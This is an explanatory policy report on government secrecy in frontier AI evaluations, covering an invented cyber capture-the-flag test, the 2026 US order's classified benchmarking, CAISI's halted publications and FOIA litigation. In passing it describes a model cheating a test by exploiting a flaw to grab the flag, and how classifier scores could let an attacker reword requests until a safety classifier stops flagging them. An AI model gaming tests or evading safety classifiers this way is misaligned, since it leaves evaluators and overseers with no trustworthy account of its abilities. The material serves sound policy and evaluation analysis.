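# Government Secrecy in Frontier AI Evaluation and the Case for Shared Public-Private Evaluators

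## What a frontier model evaluation produces and who may see it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and evaluate them before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Since 2023, governments have also tested frontier models, mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

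Government testers have information that almost nobody else has. Some of it would help an attacker, and some would help a hospital's security staff, a rival company, or a voter who wonders whether the tests are any good. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Whether that was wise depends partly on what a test produces, because one test yields several things and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

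### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models. They have the model itself and employ the people who know best how to get results from it, but they also have a product to sell. A government body has no product to sell and can draw on national security information that companies lack. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists access to this information as an advantage. An outside evaluator is a company, nonprofit or university group that belongs to neither the developer nor the government, and its contract usually determines what it may see and publish. The common term "third-party evaluator" covers both government bodies and outside evaluators, which is unhelpful when discussing secrecy because only a government can classify what its testers find.

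The British testing body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has built up its team since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The American body began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) records the change. In 2026 it took a third name, which is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the record so far uses the name CAISI.

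CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

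### An invented cyber evaluation from start to finish

The following case is an illustration. The model, the numbers and the decision are invented; the methods are ones that real testers describe.

A developer plans to release a model in five weeks and gives a government body three weeks to test it. The testers want to know whether the model could break into a small company's network without human help.

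The two sides first agree on access. The testers ask for the version customers will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They also ask to be able to switch the surrounding filters on and off. NIST states that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If a model with safeguards refuses to attack a network, testers cannot tell whether it could have succeeded. Users may also find a way around the safeguards, and a thief who steals the model may remove them. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates maximal capability evaluations, which look for the upper limit of a dangerous ability before safeguards are added, from safeguard evaluations, which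 measure the danger that remains afterwards.

When testers evaluate a model with its safeguards off, they hold something more dangerous than the product, and UK AISI accepts that evaluators' work may produce systems that need protection of their own. The developer, meanwhile, worries about handing an unreleased product to outsiders. The testers don't want the developer to record what they type, because its staff could then read the test questions and the next model might train on them. The developer therefore promises in the agreement not to log the testers' inputs.

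The testers choose 40 "capture the flag" problems, in which the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. UK AISI uses this format extensively because software can check the answer. The 40 problems must span different skills, since performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work and a failure in one shows little about the rest. The testers settle the tasks and the scoring rule and draft the report before they use the model. UK AISI compares this to preregistration in science. Doing this work early saves time when a release date is close and makes it harder to pick a convenient scoring rule once the results are in.

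The next step is elicitation, the use of prompts, tools and effort to bring out a model's full ability. The model attempts each of the 40 tasks five times, for 200 runs in total. With plain prompts and no safeguards, it succeeds in 34 runs, or 17 percent. The testers then spend a week building a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. They tune the scaffold on ten separate practice problems, because tuning it on the test itself would inflate the score. On a fresh set of 200 runs, the model succeeds in 84, or 42 percent. The customer version, with its safeguards on, succeeds in 12 runs, or 6 percent. All three figures are correct, and they describe much the same model. Even the highest is only a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI wrote of its own elicitation that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach what a well-motivated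 attacker might.

Each of the 600 runs leaves a transcript, a full record of what the model wrote, the commands it issued and their output. The transcript of a successful run can be close to instructions for the attack. It may also show cheating that can't be detected from the score alone, such as finding the flag through a flaw in the test without breaking into anything.

Each run here is scored by whether the model retrieves the flag. (For open-ended questions, human experts or a second AI model grade answers against a marking scheme.) The testers also have to choose a threshold, the level of measured capability at which a model is treated differently. They have set it at 20 of the 40 tasks solved at least once in five attempts, and the model exceeds it by solving 23. If they had instead required success in half of all runs, the same model would have fallen short at 42 percent. The threshold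 should be based on a risk model, an account of how an ability could lead to real harm. UK AISI notes that a detailed risk model often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors.

The testers concluded that the model can probably break into a small, poorly defended network unaided. In UK AISI's view, the opposite conclusion would not have certified the model as safe, because the science of evaluation is still too young for that.

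After talks with officials, the developer delays general release by a month, strengthens the filters, and gives the model first to 30 organisations that defend critical systems.

### The eight parts

The invented evaluation has produced eight things, and someone could release or withhold each of them.

| Part | What it covers | Who holds it first |
|---|---|---|
| Access conditions | Which versions of the model the testers get, for how long, with which safeguards off, and what the developer may record | Developer and tester |
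| Tasks | The problems and their answers | Tester |
| Elicitation methods | The prompts, tools and effort behind the result | Tester, sometimes with the developer's advice |
| Transcripts | The full record of each run | Tester, and the developer if it keeps logs |
| Scores | The measured results and the rule for counting them | Tester |
| Threshold | The level at which the model's treatment changes | Whoever set it, whether a developer or a government |
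| Verdict | The judgement about what the scores mean, including whether the model passed the threshold | Tester |
| Consequence | What happens to the model afterwards | Developer, and any officials involved |

A developer that tests its own model holds all eight parts of the evaluation. Once a government body or an outside evaluator joins in, the parts and the power to release them are divided among the organizations involved.

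### Three kinds of secrecy

Classified material is information the government has formally ordered kept secret, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules. The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials with specific authority may classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The government must own, produce or control the information, it must fall under one of the order's listed subjects, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. One listed subject is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, which could cover much of a cyber evaluation. A company cannot classify information, so if a developer ran the invented test by itself, on its own machines, that would not make the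 alarming result classified.

A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified material. To see any, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. This means that someone in the executive branch has decided the person requires that particular information for a lawful government task. A professor with a Top Secret clearance who wants to check the scoring of the 40 tasks has no right to see them unless officials decide that the check serves the government's work.

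The official who classified information can declassify it, as can a successor, a supervisor, or someone to whom the agency has delegated that power. The classifying official must also set an end date. If no earlier date suits, the default is ten years, with up to 25 allowed, which is a long time for a finding about an AI model. The order forbids classifying information to conceal an administrative error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. People with lawful access to the information may challenge a classification they think improper. Outsiders can request a review, but they must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it.

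Some of the unclassified material that the government withholds has the legal label "controlled unclassified information." Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), officials may restrict unclassified information only when a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it. They may share labeled material with people outside government for a lawful government purpose, and that sharing does not count as public release. The agency that applied the label can remove it.

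The rest has no label. An agency finishes a report and doesn't publish it, so nobody has to give a reason or set an end date, and the agency could release it at any time. CAISI seems to be an example. The Associated Press found in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why in August. Much of the unpublished research is probably unclassified, since NIST gives CAISI the job of leading *unclassified* evaluations. Some may be classified, because CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments.

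Contract or trade-secret law keeps commercially confidential material private to protect a company. The developer imposes this secrecy and can normally waive it. The secrecy still applies when the government holds the information. UK AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and restricts access to named lists of staff, so a need-to-know rule can apply to material that nobody has classified. In the United States, anyone may request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a dispute over grocery stores' food-stamp sales. Information qualifies if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance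 of privacy. A developer's account of its safeguards would easily qualify. Scores that government testers generate fit the exemption less well because the government did not obtain them from the company, though a score might still reveal something the company supplied.

### Why "classified or public" is a false choice

A declassified report may still go unpublished. The hypothetical test report could lose its Secret classification and remain unpublished because the agency prefers not to release it or because the developer's contract forbids release. Someone who wants the report made public has to know which kind of secrecy applies, because a different person can lift each kind.

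A government can release different parts of a finding to different audiences, from cleared officials to the general public, an approach usually called tiered disclosure. The Obama administration's order requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not. Where the secret portion is small, officials should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, or else prepare a version they can distribute more widely. In the invented case, the government could publish the verdict and the consequence, share the elicitation methods with other qualified testers, and withhold the 40 tasks for use on the next model.

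These parts cannot be fully separated, however. Suppose the government publishes scores and verdicts but keeps the threshold secret. If a model that solves 19 tasks stays below the threshold and one that solves 23 reaches it, readers can infer that the threshold is between 20 and 23. A delayed release may also reveal the verdict. The order accounts for a related problem by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal individually. Withholding information can also make published results hard to interpret. A score of 42 percent means little to a reader who cannot learn whether the safeguards were on or how hard the testers tried.

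A decision about who should see each of the eight parts should also cover when. The developer needs the transcripts before release, while it can still fix the filters. If a transcript exposes a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker needs that section immediately, and the public can safely see it once the flaw is fixed. Customers need the verdict by the day they start using the model.

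## How the United States made its testing process secret in 2026

In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the government's AI testing into classified and unclassified work. The AI Safety Institute, a civilian unit of the Commerce Department that later became CAISI, would deal with the companies and run unclassified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, would run classified tests of cyber abilities. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, would run classified tests of nuclear risks. The institute's findings were therefore unclassified, and it published some of them.

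CAISI had no duty to publish information about its testing. Its first agreements with developers did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Officials could therefore stop publishing later without repealing any rule.

The security agencies kept their role under President Trump. On 5 June 2026 he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing. The memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to a Wall Street Journal article that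 Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On 2 June, Trump had signed the order that set up a new testing process.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed on 5 June, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the process. The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which defends civilian government networks) lead the work. They must consult several others, including the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the president's science adviser, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order does not mention CAISI.

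Section 3(a) requires officials to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models.) Officials must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause covers only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

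The order is loosely drafted. It describes the benchmarking process as "classified" but does not separately apply that label to the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats the threshold as classified too, which is probably right in practice, since a published cut-off would reveal something about the benchmark. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models reach it, or both. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, thought the clause also let the director decide when to share assessments, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

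The only provision for outsiders in section 3(a) is that officials are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This narrow provision does not cover the public, and the order does not define "researcher", set a deadline for sharing, or offer an appeal to anyone officials refuse. Because the assessments come out of a classified process, a university researcher could normally read them only with a clearance and a need to know, unless officials wrote an unclassified version.

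Section 3(b), which does not use the word "classified", calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as "covered", give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help it select "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a covered model before general release. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might be among those who benefit, because Section 2 of the order directs agencies to help them get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

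Under the order, the 30 days run back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government therefore gets the model first, the partners get it next, and the public gets it last. The order does not limit the time between the partner release and the public release. Press reports often count the 30 days back from the public release instead.

While the government has access to the model, officials must follow "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These terms protect the developer, and they would still bind officials if a test result were declassified.

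Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Developers may decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do. The disclaimer covers only section 3, however, and the government has other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". The order's text does not support that description, but a company can feel compelled to volunteer when the government can act against it by other means.

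The order also gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court. A developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not sue under the order, and neither could a hospital that officials had refused as a trusted partner.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including ONCD head Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied that the administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross.

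CAISI went on testing models and advising other agencies. Only its public work stopped.

The administration had already intervened at CAISI twice that spring. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he arrived. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that day. According to the Journal's sources, White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the order.

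The halt may have been a security precaution. A published assessment can reveal how government testers work, and an official building a classified benchmark might reasonably want a pause until someone had decided what was safe to release. A struggle over who would control testing, which the Journal also described, may also have contributed. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment.

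The instruction to stop publishing did not classify anything, and it was supposed to be temporary. Budd's letter asking about it is dated June on his office's copy. By November, three months after the order's deadline for completing the new process, CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

### The August framework

Officials circulated a draft of the voluntary framework during the summer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on it. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Policymakers had expected to see details because the order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

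White House staff went through the document with companies the next day. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration had no plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). According to Semafor, officials had meanwhile told AI companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote it.

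Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts Axios published on 4 August in *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model is one whose developer does not let others download and run it. The definition does not specify what counts as "state of the art" or a "national security risk". The framework excludes open models and expressly states that it does not restrict them after their release.

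This definition is hard to reconcile with section 3(a), which uses a measured level of cyber ability to decide whether a model is covered. One source later told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying to industry, "you know what I mean". The classified threshold may supply the precision the framework lacks, but if so, a developer who has seen only the framework cannot tell whether its model is covered and has to ask.

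Under other reported terms, employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. At this level of detail, the terms would not help anyone attack a computer network, and the public could learn a fair amount from them about how seriously the government protects the models it borrows. An attacker might learn more from the full text, for instance if it names the facilities.

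Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the White House did not let the companies in the room scan or photograph the final document, so they were relying largely on memory. They still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review the models. The final version had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models caused before release.

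The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and said that the document is still evolving. The order also does not require publication. The claim that the document is still evolving is a weaker argument than it sounds, because governments routinely publish drafts and first versions of rules, and the White House had called this one complete. The security argument is stronger for some parts of the process than for others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

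Five Democratic senators asked for a similar division on 3 August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) names them as Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. They asked how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk and which agencies would decide. In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". They also argued that a lasting process needs a statute, because companies and their customers have to understand the rules. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for publication, in a letter that Semafor obtained.

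The results of the reviews are as hidden as the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out in September that neither the administration nor a company has to release a result, or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but that description doesn't reveal what the testers found.

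### The freedom-of-information case

Two requesters tried to get the document under the Freedom of Information Act. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, told The Daily Signal that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the limits of executive power, sent requests on 7 August to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls.

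The request covered the framework's text, the participants' identities, the terms on which they joined, and the program's legal authority. It also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under section 2 of the order, and included a request for expedited processing. ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not respond to the request for expedited processing within the ten days the law allows.

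Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks only what it calls the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" and disclaims any interest in the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It argues for haste partly because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may bring more secret decisions about access. Records that arrived after an ordinary lawsuit would therefore describe reviews long finished. The complaint also argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify. These are a litigant's claims, but most of the facts behind them come from the order and from press reports that the administration has not disputed.

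The plaintiff wanted the records by 30 September, along with a Vaughn index. A Vaughn index describes each withheld document and gives the legal ground for withholding it, so that a judge can test the government's reasons without publishing the document. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists a motion for a preliminary injunction filed with the complaint. The injunction would be a court order that applied while the case continued.

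The government's first response was quick. By 15 September the Office of Science and Technology Policy had handed over 132 pages, which Protect Democracy shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost everything else was blacked out.

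On the same day, the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the records on legal authority. The administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

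ONCD refused to release the records in a letter on 30 October, written on behalf of all four defendants. The fullest account of the letter and its index is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site that links to both documents. The details below rely on its reading of them. ONCD found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page.

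| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice and privilege) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

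The framework is only seven pages long, which helps explain why companies still had questions after reading it. Officials were naming trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. The index describes those partners as cleared for access to "a covered model", so the government has treated at least one model as covered. The names come from customer lists that companies gave ONCD in confidence, which suggests that developers propose partners from among their own customers.

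The government identified the draft order in response to the request about legal authority. ONCD withheld it because it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch. The government may have no separate legal opinion on the framework, or the search may have missed one. The index lists nothing on the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE.

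### Can an unclassified framework be a national security secret?

ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is the language used for classified information. In August, the White House official had answered a question about the framework by talking about unclassified things. Whether the information is classified matters legally because Exemption 1 does not cover all sensitive information. Under the Department of Justice guide to the exemption, an official with classification authority must have made a decision that meets all four of the Obama order's conditions. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court that reviews most such cases, held that information "properly classified" under that order can be withheld.

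The official may have been speaking loosely. The quoted remarks do not name the framework, although Axios and Protect Democracy both took them to refer to it.

It is also possible that only part of the document is classified, perhaps a passage that reveals the threshold. The law would then require the government to release whatever it could reasonably separate from the secret part. ONCD maintains that nothing can be separated. That is hard to believe, because the document is supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, and at least some of those must resemble ordinary contract terms.

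Officials may also have classified the framework after August. The Obama order allows this even after someone has requested a document, as long as a senior official oversees the decision, each document is considered separately, and the government has not already officially released the information to the public. Showing the text privately to a few companies might not count as public release. But if the company staff at the August meetings had no clearances, officials were treating the framework as unclassified then, and they need to explain what changed.

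The 28 messages to AI companies raise this question even more strongly. The government can share classified information with private companies over approved systems if their staff are cleared, but it is unlikely to classify a list of a company's own customers. Exemption 4 fits these records much better, and a confidential customer list would probably qualify under the Supreme Court's grocery-store ruling.

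The remaining grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength. For Exemption 3, ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It is not obvious how this covers rules that the government wrote for companies to follow. Exemption 5 protects, among other things, advice that officials exchange before making a decision. That protection generally does not extend to the final policy, so the White House's statement that the framework was complete would weaken the government's case. Forlini (2026), reporting for Fortune on 4 August, described the companies as reviewing a "current draft", which would strengthen it. ONCD also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents but fits poorly with a text that officials had shown to half a dozen companies.

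Agencies commonly claim several exemptions at once so that they can still withhold a record if they lose on one. To obtain the framework, Protect Democracy would have to defeat every exemption that covers it. The best question it can ask about Exemption 1 is who classified the document, when, and at what level. Bot Mutiny's account of the index does not include these details. Judges tend to defer to agencies about how much damage a disclosure would do, but they can insist on evidence that a classification decision took place. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed.

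### CAISI's place under the White House

On 12 October, while the case was still going on, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to a Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If that is right, Cairncross had been helping to run CAISI since around April, before he reportedly gave the instruction in June to stop publishing. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

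In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's director had been dismissed in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was among those asking for a larger budget for CAISI.

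Critics told AP that political appointees could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the unit the prominence and money it lacks. Neither side could point to an altered finding, but outsiders would have no way to notice one because CAISI's reports are unpublished.

CAISI still has a role in the framework, according to CNA, but the NSA director controls the threshold. The table below covers only the process the order created, not CAISI's own assessments.

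| Part of the evaluation | Status | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Access conditions | Withheld; ONCD now claims the national security exemption for the framework that contains them | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners; reported secure storage and access logs |
| Tasks | Classified, as part of the benchmarking process | They measure cyber ability |
| Elicitation methods | Probably classified with the benchmark | Nothing |
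| Transcripts | Probably classified with the benchmark; company material is also commercially confidential | Nothing |
| Scores | Probably classified; officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No published scores |
| Threshold | Probably classified, though the order's wording is unclear | The NSA director's role in it, and a vague definition reported by Axios |
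| Verdict | Withheld, and possibly classified | At least one model has been treated as covered; Altman disclosed that Astra went through review |
| Consequence | Partly withheld; ONCD refuses to name the trusted partners | Public release dates, and whatever companies choose to announce |

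## What keeping evaluation findings secret protects

ONCD's stated reason for withholding the framework, "grave damage to national security", could refer to several different dangers. Officials may fear that a published finding would teach someone an attack, give away a nuclear secret, or expose a weakness in a government network before technicians have fixed it. They may also want to keep a test usable for the next model, keep companies willing to take part, or keep foreign governments uncertain. Each reason justifies withholding some parts of an evaluation more than others, and most weaken with time.

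### Findings that teach misuse

A transcript of a model succeeding at a cyber test is close to a set of instructions, and a transcript from a biology test may contain a plan that an expert has spent hours improving. Even the transcript of a failed run could help an attacker by showing which approaches to skip.

Elicitation methods are hazardous because they transfer. A transcript contains the solution to one problem, but a scaffold that raises a model's success rate from 17 to 42 percent, as in the invented case, may also raise it on problems the testers never considered, and perhaps with other models.

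Methods for defeating safeguards are even more dangerous to disclose, since anyone with an account can try them. When Anthropic worked with CAISI and UK AISI on its safeguards, it gave their testers models at several levels of protection, the design of the safeguards, documented weaknesses, and the requests it prohibits. It also gave them scores from its classifiers, separate AI systems that flag harmful conversations. An attacker with those scores could reword a request a little at a time until the classifier stopped flagging it.

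Scores alone reveal much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model available only to vetted customers, reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. The model scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic also published the scale its outside experts used to rate the model's help, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biology experts' median rating was 2. A malicious reader could learn from these results that the model is good at virology, but he could have found that out by asking it a few questions.

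Publishing scores carries some risk, because an attacker can use a table comparing several models on the same dangerous task to choose which one to use. This matters most for open models, since a developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Testers can sometimes choose tasks whose results are safe to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, hoping the answers would indicate skill with harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 0.603 for that model, compared with 14 percent for biology PhDs on a subset of the questions. But Anthropic could not say what score should cause alarm, because it is unclear how skill with harmless organisms relates to the ability to make weapons.

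How long a finding stays dangerous depends on the field. A recorded cyber attack loses most of its value once the flaw is fixed, and an elicitation trick becomes obsolete when newer models succeed without it. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous for much longer because the human body can't be updated like software.

Skilled attackers can discover good prompts for themselves, so secrecy may mostly keep those prompts from defenders and other testers. This is a good argument for sharing general elicitation methods but a poor one for sharing transcripts, since very few legitimate readers need a complete working attack.

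### Questions that only a government can grade

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category of secret called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act kept. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the nuclear material in them. Ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, and the classification has an end date, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until the government decides otherwise. The Energy Department has long maintained that this applies even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, though the courts have never settled whether it can enforce that claim. On the department's view, a company could create Restricted Data if its model answered a question with nuclear weapons design information, even though the company has no power to classify anything.

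A tester needs Restricted Data both to write questions about the real obstacles to building a weapon and to mark the answers. The marks are also sensitive, because if a government scientist tells a company that its model got a weapons question wrong, the company learns something about the right answer.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked on this problem with Anthropic since February 2024. That April, its staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make the model misbehave. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Such work needs computers approved for classified data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took part in the Anthropic pilot, and in June 2026 NNSA announced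 a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with AWS as part of NNSA's own modernization (NNSA, 2026).

After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had written the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into a classifier. The two sides then had to test the classifier without NNSA sharing its secrets or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds of artificial ones, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked the resulting labels and suggested corrections, and the two sides repeated the process.

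In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary use. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, to clear them.

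The nuclear results are secret. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear tests itself, does not publish NNSA's results, and gets only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. The developer therefore does not know in detail how its own model performed, and the public knows that the testing led to a classifier but not what the tests found.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is pointless if the model never saw any nuclear secrets. This objection is incomplete because a model might combine public facts into something the government considers secret, and only a person with access to Restricted Data could recognise that it had. The unpublished results might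 show whether any model has done so.

This is the most durable argument for secrecy, because weapons physics does not go out of date. It applies to the tasks, answers, transcripts and question-by-question scores. It is less convincing for a one-line verdict, which would contain no physics. Officials could reply that a foreign weapons program would learn from a change of verdict between two models that public sources had become more useful.

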